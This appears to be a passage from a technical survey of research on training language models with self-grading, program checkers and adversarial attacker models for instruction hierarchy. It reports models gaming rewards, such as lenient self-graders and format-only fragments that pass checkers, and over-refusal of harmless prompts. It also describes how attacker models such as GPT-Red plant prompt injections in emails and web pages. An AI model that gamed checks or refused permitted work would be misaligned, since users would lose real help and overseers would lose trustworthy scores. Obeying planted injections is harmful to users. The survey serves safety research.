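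The number of training prompts may matter too. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on up to 128 problems was stable, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Some changes to a model push all its answers the same way, for example towards a favourite number. Such a change collects reward from every problem at once, while a change that affects one problem collects reward only from that problem. With enough problems, the shared change wins and the model gives the same answer to everything. The number of problems at which this happens is roughly

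N ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

Here λ is how strongly the shared change affects each answer, δ is the size of the chance imbalance that triggers the change, and G shrinks as the model's initial confidence grows. Doubling λ cuts the safe number of problems to about a quarter. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, a model that already gives its preferred answer more than about 79% of the time never collapses.

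Ding tested the theory in simulations and on a small Transformer, not on a full-sized language model, and didn't study refusals. But a refusal is an obvious candidate for the shared answer, because the same sentence can be used to refuse any prompt. If the theory applies to refusals in full-sized models, adding more prompts to SIRL could increase over-refusal, and mixing in prompts that the model confidently answers might not be enough to prevent it.

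### Rules written by people, and by the model

Entropy does not show why a response is good or bad, but a developer can instead ask the model to judge the response. The best-known early method for this is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. People wrote a short list of principles, and the model used them to criticise and rewrite its own answers to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues first used SFT to train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then used the principles to choose the better of two responses, and a reward model trained on those choices supplied the reward for RL. This replaced human labels for harmfulness, but people still supplied the preference labels for helpfulness.

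Wang and colleagues have the model write the rules as well. Their method, Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment (SGASA), is for a developer who has just noticed a new kind of attack and has only a few examples. It works as follows:

1. People supply a small set of prompts labelled "harmful" or "benign".
2. The model writes more prompts of each kind and keeps those whose label it confirms in most of several checks.
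3. The model writes a guideline for telling the two kinds apart.
4. It applies the guideline to 200 prompts and rewrites it after seeing up to eight harmful prompts that it answered and eight benign ones that it refused. It does this four times.
5. It tries all five versions on another 200 prompts and keeps the one with the best average of correct refusals and correct answers.

The model can then be given the guideline with each request, or trained to follow it without seeing it. To create the training data, the model answers prompts that include the guideline, and a simple rule is used to keep only the responses that refuse harmful prompts or answer benign ones. The model is then trained with SFT to give those responses without the guideline. This is like BCT with the roles swapped, because here the added text improves the response.

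The table gives results on disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes from WildJailbreak, with GPT-4o judging any response that wasn't an explicit refusal.

| Model | Version | Harmful prompts with no unsafe answer | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| | Guideline in the prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| | Guideline absorbed by SFT | 90.0% | 83.3% |
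| Qwen3-14B | Original | 52.4% | 96.2% |
| | Guideline in the prompt | 92.4% | 96.2% |
| | Guideline absorbed by SFT | 94.3% | 80.9% |

Reading the guideline made both models much safer with almost no downside. After training, they no longer needed the guideline, but they refused 17% to 19% of the harmless prompts. In one case, Qwen3-8B reasoned that a whimsical story request was acceptable and then refused it. Another round of DPO fixed that example but barely changed the averages. The trained models still answered at least 95% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which look less like jailbreaks.

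Not every model can write a good guideline. Qwen3-4B wrote one that said to respond as usual to clearly fictional requests, which allowed harmful requests framed as fiction. With that guideline, its combined score on WildJailbreak was 77.6%, lower than the 86.0% it reached with a fixed prompt based on OpenAI's usage policies. Qwen3-4B was much better at applying a good guideline than at writing one, and it reached 92.8% with the guideline Qwen3-8B wrote.

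The trained models also remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which succeeded 28% to 65% of the time, compared with 54% to 84% against the original models.

SGASA's self-evaluation was fairly trustworthy. In five of six cases, the guideline version the model chose was also the best on new prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. This is probably because the model has little room to inflate its own scores. The score only measures whether the model's decision to refuse or answer matches the prompt's label, and those labels derive from the examples that people marked. The model's weights also stay fixed while it compares guidelines, so it can't raise a score by changing how it judges.

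### A model that grades its own work

Self-judgement is much riskier when the grades also train the grader. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied this with instructions that contain several requirements. A language model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A grader then answers the questions about a response, and the reward is the share answered yes. In the paper's example, a user asks for a numbered list of two mystery books, with an author and a reason for each, ending in a set phrase. That makes five requirements, so a response that leaves out only the authors gets a reward of 0.8.

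A checklist can make the reward less noisy. If the grader's errors on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K). For five questions that limit is 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a single verdict. But averaging doesn't correct a grader that is too lenient on every question.

The researchers trained Command R7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and tested it on IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow instructions.

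| Grader during training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.9% |
| Exact checks by a program | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84.2% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | Almost no change |
| The model in training, without safeguards | 55.1% |
| The model in training, with safeguards | 77.0% |

The model made little progress when a frozen copy graded its responses, which shows that the starting model was too weak a grader to teach itself much. When the grader was allowed to change during training, the model lost 19 points. If the same weights write and grade the responses, training can raise the reward by improving the responses or by making the grader more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the end point of this growing leniency "always-yes collapse", in which the grader approves nearly everything and the reward no longer distinguishes good responses from bad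 ones.

The safeguards included training the grader on examples with known labels and on selected responses from its own recent training, taking several votes on each question, and penalising over-generous grades. The best run gained 3.1 points in 100 updates. The runs with outside graders lasted 500 updates, so their larger gains aren't directly comparable. All four runs with safeguards used labelled examples, so the successful version of self-grading still needed gold labels.

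The results also depended on the quality of the checklist questions. A much stronger model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the checklists for the main experiments. When Command R7B's starting version wrote them instead, with gpt-oss-20b as the grader, the score after 200 updates was 75.1%, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek R1's checklists.

Besides becoming lenient, self-grading can go wrong when responses become more persuasive without becoming better. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Qwen3-4B went through five rounds of preference training based on its own verdicts. Its approval of its answers stayed near 90%, while its accuracy on new questions rose by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error. When the researchers used the same data and algorithm but rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's approval wasn't inflated.

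Checking with another model wouldn't necessarily have exposed the problem. After the first round, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they hadn't all accepted before, including 117 that none of them had accepted. A strict judge did help. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 13% of its own incorrect answers, compared with 65% for Qwen3-4B, and its approval rate later drifted less from its accuracy.

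Training a model to judge answers may be useful even when its judgements make a poor reward. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trained models only to check whether their own answers were safe, and their answers became safer. Compared with models trained on safe responses, these models resisted unfamiliar jailbreaks better and were safer after a later stage of RL, but they did less well on harmful requests similar to those in the training data.

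## How can a program replace the gold answer when instructions conflict?

A model that grades its own work can grow more lenient during training, but a short program always gives the same response the same verdict. Suppose a system message says "answer in lowercase only". A user asks for the capital of France and adds "answer in capitals". The system message ranks higher, so the reply should be in lowercase. This checker, in the programming language Python, decides whether it is:

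```
def check(response):
    return response.islower()
```

The second line returns "true" if the response contains at least one letter and no capitals. "paris" passes, while "Paris" and "PARIS" fail.

In RL, the checker program scores each of the model's replies 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so nobody has to write a gold answer. If two replies out of four pass, GRPO gives them an advantage of 1 and the other two an advantage of −1. The checker can also score replies that nobody foresaw, such as a lowercase poem about the Seine.

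The checker never reads the user's message. The reply should be in lowercase no matter how the user argues for capitals, so one checker works for any number of conflicting messages. Guo and colleagues depend on this. They allow conflicting text only in the lower-ranking message, so they can write and test each checker before they know what that message will contain.

But "banana" and "i don't know" also pass. A developer could require the reply to contain "paris", but then somebody has to know that Paris is the right answer, and that knowledge is a gold label. A checker avoids gold labels only for requirements it can verify from the instruction alone.

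### The hierarchy as a rule about sets

In symbols, the procedure that Guo and colleagues use for the instruction hierarchy is a rule about sets of responses. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set that obeys the instructions at rank i, counting down from the system message. At each rank, the allowed set becomes

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

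The symbol ∩ means the responses that two sets share. In the example, the system message reduces the allowed set to lowercase replies. Some lowercase replies are one sentence long, so if the developer asks for a single sentence, the set shrinks to those. The user then asks for capitals. No reply in the set is in capitals, so the set stays as it is, and the model should answer in one lowercase sentence.

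Whether two instructions conflict can depend on how one defines the sets. If "lowercase only" means "no capital letters" and "in capitals" means "no lowercase letters", the reply "7" satisfies both, and a user who asks how many days are in a week should get it. The checker above would reject "7" because it contains no letters.

The rule also treats all instructions at one rank as a single block. Suppose a higher-ranked instruction requires lowercase, and the user asks for an answer in capitals and in French. No lowercase reply satisfies the user's whole request, so a model following the rule literally would ignore the request for French as well as the one for capitals. A helpful model would answer in lowercase French.

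Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, avoid this by splitting the prompt into single instructions. A classifier compares each pair and flags contradictions. Each instruction gets a weight according to its rank, and a solver (a program that searches for the best combination under fixed rules) picks the set with the highest total weight that contains no flagged pair. With weights of 100 for the system, 10 for the user and 1 for tools, keeping the system's "lowercase" and the user's "French" scores 110, while keeping the user's "capitals" and "French" scores 20. The gaps between weights have to be large, because with these weights eleven user instructions could outweigh one from the system.

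Checking instructions in pairs can miss conflicts. Any two of "use exactly three words", "name Paris and Rome" and "name Oslo and Cairo" are compatible, but no reply satisfies all three. The classifier can also make mistakes, and the solver then works from the wrong result.

The solver can run on every request, but this adds delay, so Yang and colleagues also train the model to make the same choices without the solver. They use pairs of responses, one that obeys the higher-ranking instruction and one that obeys the overruled one. This training needs no human labels, but unlike RL with a checker, it needs someone or something to write the responses.

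### Having a model write the checkers

Training needs thousands of checkers, and writing them by hand would be slow. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, had a language model write them. Their method, AutoIF, deals with ordinary instructions and not with conflicts between ranks, but later work on conflicts uses many of the same steps:

1. People write a small set of instructions with one constraint each, and the model writes variations on them.
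2. For each instruction, the model writes several checkers and several tests. A test is a sample response together with the verdict it should get.
3. A program runs every checker on every test. It discards checkers that get half or fewer of the tests right, and tests that half or fewer of the checkers get right.
4. The model translates each remaining checker back into an instruction. A classifier removes cases where this contradicts the original.
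5. The model answers real users' questions with the instruction attached, and the checkers sort its answers into passes and failures.

Passing answers can serve as targets for SFT, and a pass and a failure together make a preference pair for DPO.

Step 3 is permissive enough to keep some faulty checkers. Suppose the model writes three checkers for "answer in lowercase only", and the third looks only at the first letter. The tests are "paris", which should pass, and "PARIS" and "paris, France", which should fail. The third checker accepts "paris, France" but gets the other two tests right, so it scores 67% and is kept. An answer has to pass more than half of the checkers, so the two correct checkers outvote the faulty one. The vote fails if most of the checkers share a fault, which is a real risk when one model writes them all. When Dong and colleagues raised the pass rate that checkers needed,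 they were left with less data, but the trained model followed instructions better.

The table shows results on IFEval and FollowBench. Unlike IFEval, FollowBench includes open-ended instructions that need a strong model as judge.

| Model trained | Model that wrote the data | IFEval: before / after | FollowBench: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | Itself | 83.8% / 85.6% | 60.9% / 66.5% |
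| Qwen2-72B | Itself | 80.4% / 82.3% | 62.9% / 67.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 43.6% / 46.6% | 52.3% / 56.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 43.6% / 59.5% | 52.3% / 55.7% |

The first two rows show that a model can improve on data it wrote itself, although the gains on IFEval were small. In the third row, most of the gain came from the filters. Without any filters, Qwen2-7B would have improved by only 0.8 points on IFEval instead of 3.0.

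GPT-4 produced a much larger gain on IFEval than Qwen2-72B did. It also solved 87.5% of the problems on a coding test, compared with 73.9% for Qwen2-72B. Dong and colleagues suggest that coding ability strongly affects the quality of the data. Replacing human verdicts with programs therefore still depends on a model that can write good programs.

### Adding a conflicting instruction

*Beyond Oracle*, by Huang and colleagues, applies this approach to the instruction hierarchy. Each training example contains an instruction the model should obey, a second instruction that conflicts with it, and a checker that tests whether the response follows the first. In the running example, these would be the request for lowercase, the request for capitals and the two-line program.

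The published code builds the examples in three stages, using OpenAI's models throughout. It first generates a basic prompt, the two instructions and the checker. Next, it generates unit tests, which are short automatic checks that the pieces work as intended. Finally, it runs the tests, throws out bad examples and has a language model repair some of the failures.

Tests can catch simple mistakes in the checker. If the model writes `lower()` instead of `islower()`, the checker returns a lowercase copy of the response rather than a verdict. Python treats any non-empty string as true, so "PARIS" passes. A test requiring "PARIS" to fail exposes the mistake, and a model given the failed test can probably correct it.

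This process produced 22,922 public examples. They contain no gold answers or examples of reasoning, so they suit both ordinary models and models that reason before they answer. Huang and colleagues report that fine-tuning on them made models follow the hierarchy better and improved results on safety tests that the data did not target.

### How many faulty checkers survive?

Huang and colleagues also analyse how reliable the cleaning is in terms of probability. The basic calculation is easy to follow with invented numbers. Let p be the share of checkers that are faulty, f the share of faulty checkers that pass the tests, and s the share of sound checkers that pass. Among the survivors,

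share faulty = p·f / ( p·f + (1 − p)·s )

Suppose 20% of 1,000 checkers are faulty, and the tests pass 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Then 760 sound checkers and 20 faulty ones pass, so about 2.6% of those that pass are faulty. In a dataset the size of Huang and colleagues', that rate would mean nearly 600 faulty examples.

Repair recovers some of the 220 rejected checkers. If a model rewrites them all and half of the new versions are faulty, about 105 sound checkers and 11 faulty ones would pass the same tests. The dataset would grow from 780 to about 896 examples, but the share of faulty checkers would rise slightly, to 3.5%, because the checkers that need repair tend to be the difficult ones.

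A second, independent round of testing with the same error rates would reduce the faulty share from 2.6% to about 0.3%. But tests from the same model are unlikely to be independent. If a model takes "answer in capitals" to mean that each word should start with a capital, it may write a checker and a test that both make this mistake, so the checker will pass. Guo and colleagues found that unit tests removed nearly all mismatches between checkers and their tasks, but they still reviewed the rest by hand because passing the tests doesn't prove a checker correct.

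The damage also depends on the kind of fault and on how the developer uses the checker:

- A checker that accepts everything does little harm in GRPO, because equal scores give every response an advantage of zero. It does more harm when it selects answers for SFT, because it lets the bad ones through.
- A checker that reverses the verdicts trains the model to disobey.
- A checker with a gap, such as one that looks only at the first letter, rewards good responses along with bad ones. RL may then teach the model to exploit the gap.

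### Learning to reason about priority

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) uses checkers to train models that reason before they answer. Its dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 pairs of system and user messages. Each system message sets a constraint that a program can check, such as a format, quantity or keyword. In half the pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's message to conflict with that constraint.

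In one pair, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user wants a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. Claude added a request to avoid special formatting. The system message did not change, so the original checker still applies.

During training, the model gets an extra instruction to think about how the two messages relate, with a reminder that the system message takes precedence. The model then writes its reasoning and an answer, and the checker supplies the reward for GRPO. Most of the models took 12 to 18 hours to train on four GPUs.

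The table gives accuracy on the conflicts in IHEval, a separate test of the instruction hierarchy. The middle column shows how much the extra instruction helped before any training.

| Model | Reasoning only | With the extra instruction | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
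| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Training added 17 to 23 points for the four smaller models but only 1.5 for the largest. The largest model already did well when the prompt told it which message took precedence, so it had little to learn from this kind of conflict. The gains of about 20 points may not carry over to stronger models.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy on conflicts in longer conversations also rose, from 40.6% to 84.5%, although the training data had only single exchanges. On conflicts involving text returned by tools, its accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 38.7%. The training data contained no tool messages, so the model seems to have learned more about system and user messages than about ranks in general.

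Qwen3-8B scored 63.5% on IHEval's conflicts when Zheng and colleagues trained it on the full dataset, and 54.0% when they trained it on the same number of pairs without conflicts. The model also wrote more about priority after training on the full dataset. Claude judged that 92% of its reasoning on conflicts considered how the two messages related, up from 68% with the extra instruction alone. Making the trained model reason for longer brought no further benefit.

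### Checkers compared with a teacher's answers

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model's answers would have worked as well. They had gpt-oss-120b write reasoning and answers for the same prompts, then used SFT to train Qwen3-8B on 60,000 of them. One version changed all the model's weights, and another used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The table also includes RL with random rewards.

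| Training of Qwen3-8B | IHEval conflicts | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (extra instruction only) | 46.5% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| RL with random rewards | 41.1% | 77.7% | 91.0% |
| SFT on teacher's answers that passed the checkers | 65.3% | 67.9% | 75.8% |
| SFT with LoRA on unfiltered teacher's answers | 66.4% | 78.3% | 85.8% |
| RL with checkers | 63.5% | 80.6% | 94.2% |

Training on the teacher's answers improved the model's handling of conflicts slightly more than training with the checkers did. But it also reduced general ability, and the loss was large when SFT changed all the weights. Training with the checkers avoided that loss, which is a better argument for using them than their effect on conflicts. Training on the same prompts with random rewards did not help, so the gain came from the checkers' verdicts.

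These gains came from imperfect data, because Zheng and colleagues decided that filtering would cost too much. They had Claude check 500 of the rewritten pairs, and it judged that 87.5% conflicted. The rest probably did little harm, since a pair without a conflict still trains the model to follow the system message.

A checker that no longer suits the rewritten request would be a more serious fault. To look for this, Zheng and colleagues had Claude answer both the original and rewritten prompts. Its responses passed the checkers 66.4% of the time on the original prompts and 58.1% on the rewritten ones. The researchers attribute the drop to harder conflicts, which is plausible, but some checkers might also reject good responses, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

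### Passing the check without doing the task

In VerIH, the checker tests only the system message's constraint, so a reply that ignores the user's question can still earn the full reward. Some models learned to do something similar when Zheng and colleagues trained them without letting them reason first.

On IFBench, another test scored by programs, Phi-4-mini-reasoning often wrote meaningless fragments that satisfied the format but ignored the rest of the request. Its score still rose from 19% to about 45%, higher than the 33% it reached when trained with reasoning. Qwen3-8B handled only 57% of IHEval's prompts without conflicts correctly, compared with 90% when trained with reasoning. Qwen3-14B answered only 13% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

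Reasoning during training largely prevented these problems, though the experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps a model that first works out what each message asks for is more likely to address the user's request in its answer. Relying on reasoning to prevent these problems in a new model would be risky. A developer can also add tasks on which a refusal fails the check, as Guo and colleagues do, and should read some of the responses, because the score doesn't measure anything the checker leaves out.

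### Instructions that no program can check

A program can easily tell whether a reply is in lowercase, but not whether it is warm or suits a nervous beginner. AutoIF discards instructions that a program can't check, but its results suggest that training on checkable ones helps somewhat with the others, since every model in its results table improved on FollowBench. Still, better checkers seem to help mostly with what checkers can measure. When GPT-4 wrote the data, Qwen2-7B gained 15.9 points on IFEval's checkable instructions and only 3.4 on FollowBench.

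Another option is to use a strong model as the judge. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has DeepSeek-V3.2 score each response twice from 0 to 1, once for compliance with the system message, ignoring the user message, and once for how well it serves the user, ignoring the system message. Training then maximises the average user score while requiring the average system score to be at least a chosen threshold, τ.

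To enforce the condition, HIPO gives each response a combined advantage:

combined advantage = user advantage + λ · system advantage

The weight λ rises when the average system score is below τ and falls when it is above τ, but never goes below zero. Suppose the model samples "PARIS" and "paris". The user judge scores "PARIS" higher and the system judge scores "paris" higher, so "PARIS" gets a user advantage of 1 and a system advantage of −1, and "paris" gets the reverse. The combined advantage of "paris" is λ − 1, so training favours it only if λ is greater than 1.

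This rule is weaker than the one on sets because the threshold applies to an average, and half of the training prompts contain no conflict. With τ at 0.7, a model could satisfy it by scoring 0.95 on the prompts without conflicts and 0.45 on those with conflicts. But HIPO can handle personas and other requirements that a program can't check, and it rewards the model for being useful to the user, which VerIH's checkers do not. Chen and colleagues report gains in both respects on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The judge's scores, however, are oracle labels and are open to reward hacking.

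### A reward model made from the instructions

Ren and colleagues train a classifier on the model's answers with and without each constraint, then use it instead of a strong judge to reward the model for following constraints such as tone. For a request to explain rain in a warm tone, they would label the model's warm answer "obeys" and its plain answer "does not obey" in the training data.

For instructions with several constraints, the researchers add one at a time. If cₖ is the constraint added at step k, oₖ is the answer that the model writes with it, and oₖ₋₁ is the answer from the step before, the classifier minimises

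loss = −Σₖ [ log f(oₖ, cₖ) + log( 1 − f(oₖ₋₁, cₖ) ) ]

Here f is the classifier's estimated probability that an answer obeys a constraint. If f is 0.8 for the warm answer and 0.3 for the plain one, the loss is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.7, or about 0.58. A classifier that always guessed 0.5 would have a loss of about 1.39.

In RL, programs score the checkable constraints, the classifier scores the others, and the reward is the average. A reply that is in lowercase, is one sentence long and has a 0.7 probability of being warm according to the classifier gets (1 + 1 + 0.7) / 3, or 0.9. Training includes versions of each instruction with one to five constraints, so the model can earn rewards on easy versions before it can follow the hard ones.

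The labels are only guesses. The model may write warmly without being asked, in which case the second label is wrong, or it may fail to write warmly when asked. More fundamentally, the classifier learns what the model writes when asked to be warm. If the model responds by adding exclamation marks, the classifier will probably reward exclamation marks.

The guesses nevertheless worked almost as well as human labels. A classifier trained on them was 85.3% accurate on held-out examples, compared with 86.1% for one trained on human labels. Noise in the automatic labels was therefore not the main limit on accuracy.

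Ren and colleagues compared the classifier with other reward models by using each to train a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The second column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how well each reward model's ranking of responses agrees with people's rankings, for instructions with five constraints. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Reward model | Agreement with people | IFEval after training | FollowBench after training |
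|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| QwQ-32B, judging each constraint | 74.8 | 72.5% | 51.1% |
| QwQ-32B, judging the whole response | 73.2 | 69.9% | 45.8% |
| Classifier made from the instructions | 61.2 | 71.7% | 49.1% |
| Same-sized model trained to rank responses | 48.8 | 65.6% | 39.4% |

QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, was the best judge and gave the best results when it judged each constraint separately. The classifier came close and ran more than 120 times as fast. Judging the whole response at once worked less well, probably because a response got no reward unless it met every constraint, so the model rarely had a reward to learn from.

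Two ablations each removed one part of the method. Training only on the full instructions, without the easier versions, lowered the IFEval score by 4.0 points. Replacing the programs with the classifier for every constraint lowered it by 4.2 points. This change also lowered the score on Collie, a test with precise requirements such as word counts, by 6.9 points, to below the model's score before training. Programs are therefore better than a learned classifier for constraints they can check.

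The method also doesn't yet address the instruction hierarchy. The researchers designed the constraints in each request to be compatible, so the results don't show how well the classifier would enforce a system message's demand for a warm tone when the user insists on a curt one. In principle, a developer could apply the classifier to the system message's constraint alone, as VerIH does with its checkers.

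Ren and colleagues argue that their reliance on GPT-4o to write the constraints explains little of the gain. They note that SFT on the same instructions, with answers from QwQ-32B, raised the same model's IFEval score by only 1 point. This shows that the reward mattered, but not that a weaker model could have written the constraints, because both experiments used GPT-4o's. AutoIF's much larger gain on IFEval with GPT-4 gives reason to doubt that a weaker model could, as does Dash and colleagues' finding that a small model's checklists made a worse reward than DeepSeek R1's. To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the training with constraints that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote itself.

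## What does an attacker that learns during training add?

A model learns from a checker's verdicts only while it still makes some mistakes. With GRPO, for example, the model learns nothing from an attack if all its responses pass. Suppose it writes eight responses to each attack. About 99% of attacks produce a mixture of passes and failures if the model resists half the time, but only about 8% do if it resists 99% of the time. A fixed set of attacks therefore provides less training signal as the model improves.

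The model may also learn to recognise the attacks in the set without getting better at resisting others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that this happens quickly when the set is small. Zheng and colleagues' training data has this weakness because Claude wrote each conflicting message once, before training began.

An attacker that can test its prompts on the current model keeps finding ones on which that model fails. Nobody has to write correct answers, as long as there is a way to check whether an attack worked. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one language model to find inputs that made another produce harmful text. Newer methods use such failures directly in training.

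### A conversation with an empty slot

IH-Challenge, the dataset that Guo and colleagues built to teach the instruction hierarchy, consists of unfinished conversations. For example, the system message might require the word "kiwi" in every response, while the user's message is blank. A checker looks for the word. Guo and colleagues used the dataset to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, as follows:

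1. An attacker model reads the higher-ranking instruction and drafts a message to fill the slot.
2. A tool inserts the draft, gets a response from the current version of GPT-5-Mini and runs the checker. The attacker sees the verdict and sometimes the response.
3. The attacker revises its draft and tries again, until it chooses to stop or runs out of attempts.
4. GPT-5-Mini writes several responses to the final message. The checker scores them, and RL makes the passing ones more likely.

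The attacker is frozen, but its attacks still get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving. It also follows instructions to try several strategies, which makes the attacks more varied.

### Keeping the tasks fair

Guo and colleagues followed three rules when they designed the tasks. The first is that a task should be easy apart from the conflict between instructions, because a model may fail a hard task for reasons unrelated to whose instruction it followed. The task also has to stay easy whatever the attacker writes. Otherwise the attacker could win by making it harder, for instance by turning a short count into a count of thousands of words.

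The second rule is that a program must be able to grade every response. This is possible even for some tasks that seem to need a gold answer, such as finding the latest city named in a message and printing it in a fixed format, because a checker can apply the task's rule to whatever message the attacker writes and work out the answer itself. The checkers are the closest thing to an oracle in this method, since they define what counts as obeying and people reviewed them by hand at the end, though only once per task and not for each response.

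The third rule is that no shortcut should earn a high reward on every task. Many tasks tell the model to protect a password or PIN, so a model could pass them by refusing everything. Guo and colleagues therefore added tasks in which the attacker rewords a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses. They tested the effect by leaving out some kinds of task.

| Training tasks | Conflicts handled correctly | Harmless requests handled correctly | Safety | Helpfulness |
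|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless requests | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Without the harmless requests or the single-rule tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 95.7% | 75.1% |

The last two columns come from conversations on sensitive topics, with a safety policy in the system message. Leaving out the harmless requests made the model slightly safer but much less helpful. Also leaving out the tasks with only one rule restored most of the lost helpfulness. The model probably learned much of its over-refusal from those tasks, since refusing is often enough to obey a single rule about secrecy.

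### What the training cost GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues mixed in some ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect the model's other abilities. This worked better for science and mathematics than for conversation.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
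| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Harmless requests like those in training | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests from TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents these results under the heading "No capability regressions", but the two conversational scores fell, which Guo and colleagues call slight regressions. The checkers may have contributed to the drops, because they reward obedience to a rule and give no credit for a pleasant or thorough answer.

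The model scored perfectly on harmless requests, but it had trained on very similar ones, so TensorTrust, a separate set of password games, is a better test. In the version used here, the higher-ranking message permits what the user asks for. The score hardly changed, so the training apparently neither increased nor reduced over-refusal there. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

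### Training the attacker too

A frozen attacker can revise a message, but it does not retain what worked for the next task. GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is an attacker that learns. Its developers trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and played against a varied group of defender models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of RL to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

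Most of the games start from ordinary tasks, such as searching the web or handling email. Each round works as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack (such as the body of one email) and a harmful goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tests it on the defender and revises it. It sees the defender's responses and often the probabilities of their tokens.
3. GPT-Red submits one attack, and the program discards the earlier attempts.
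4. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the game, and GPT-Red gets no reward.
5. The defender continues its task with a valid attack in place, and RL updates both models.

GPT-Red earns a reward if its attack succeeds. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it gains little by abandoning tasks that look suspicious.

The most direct evidence that the attacker's learning helps comes from a smaller experiment on IH-Challenge. Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5 model against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, or an attacker that trained alongside the model. The model improved fastest and became most robust when the attacker trained alongside it.

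Learning can also narrow the range of attacks an attacker tries. When trained against only one defender, attackers often settled on a single kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which rewards the attacker for probing each one. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

The finished attacker did well on tasks it had not trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the attacker found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a challenge in red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), compared with 13% for people. Part of this advantage came from a tool for testing and revising attacks, because GPT-5.5 also did much better with that tool, even without the extra training. In another test, which had ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the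 easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

### What counts as a successful attack?

In self-play, scoring mistakes affect both sides, and training can reward the attacker for exploiting them. GPT-Red's three kinds of game differ in who decides whether an attack succeeded.

When a user's message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, as in IH-Challenge, programs do most of the scoring, but attackers still found gaps in these checkers. In one case, the system message banned symbols and pictograms, the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as a violation. In ordinary RL, the model tends to exploit checkers that are too lenient, but an attacker can also exploit one that is too strict. The defender then loses reward for a reasonable answer and may learn to avoid such answers.

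When GPT-Red hides instructions in emails, web pages or files, a written threat model defines what it may change and what counts as success. For example, GPT-Red may edit one email but not the tool that fetches it. Programs and language models enforce these limits. The defender must also complete its original task. Rewards for ordinary tasks often depend on known answers, so this part of the reward may well use gold labels.

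Jailbreak training depends most clearly on an oracle, because the rubric requires an outside standard of harm to measure how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful answer possible. To limit cheating by the attacker, one filter rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or similar change, and another rejects messages that no real user would plausibly write. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections.

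### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for the RL training of GPT-5.6, the model OpenAI wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 therefore took no part in the self-play and trained on attacks from an attacker that had stopped learning. OpenAI had already trained several earlier models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red. The cycle continues between releases, because each new model can serve as a tougher opponent for the next attacker.

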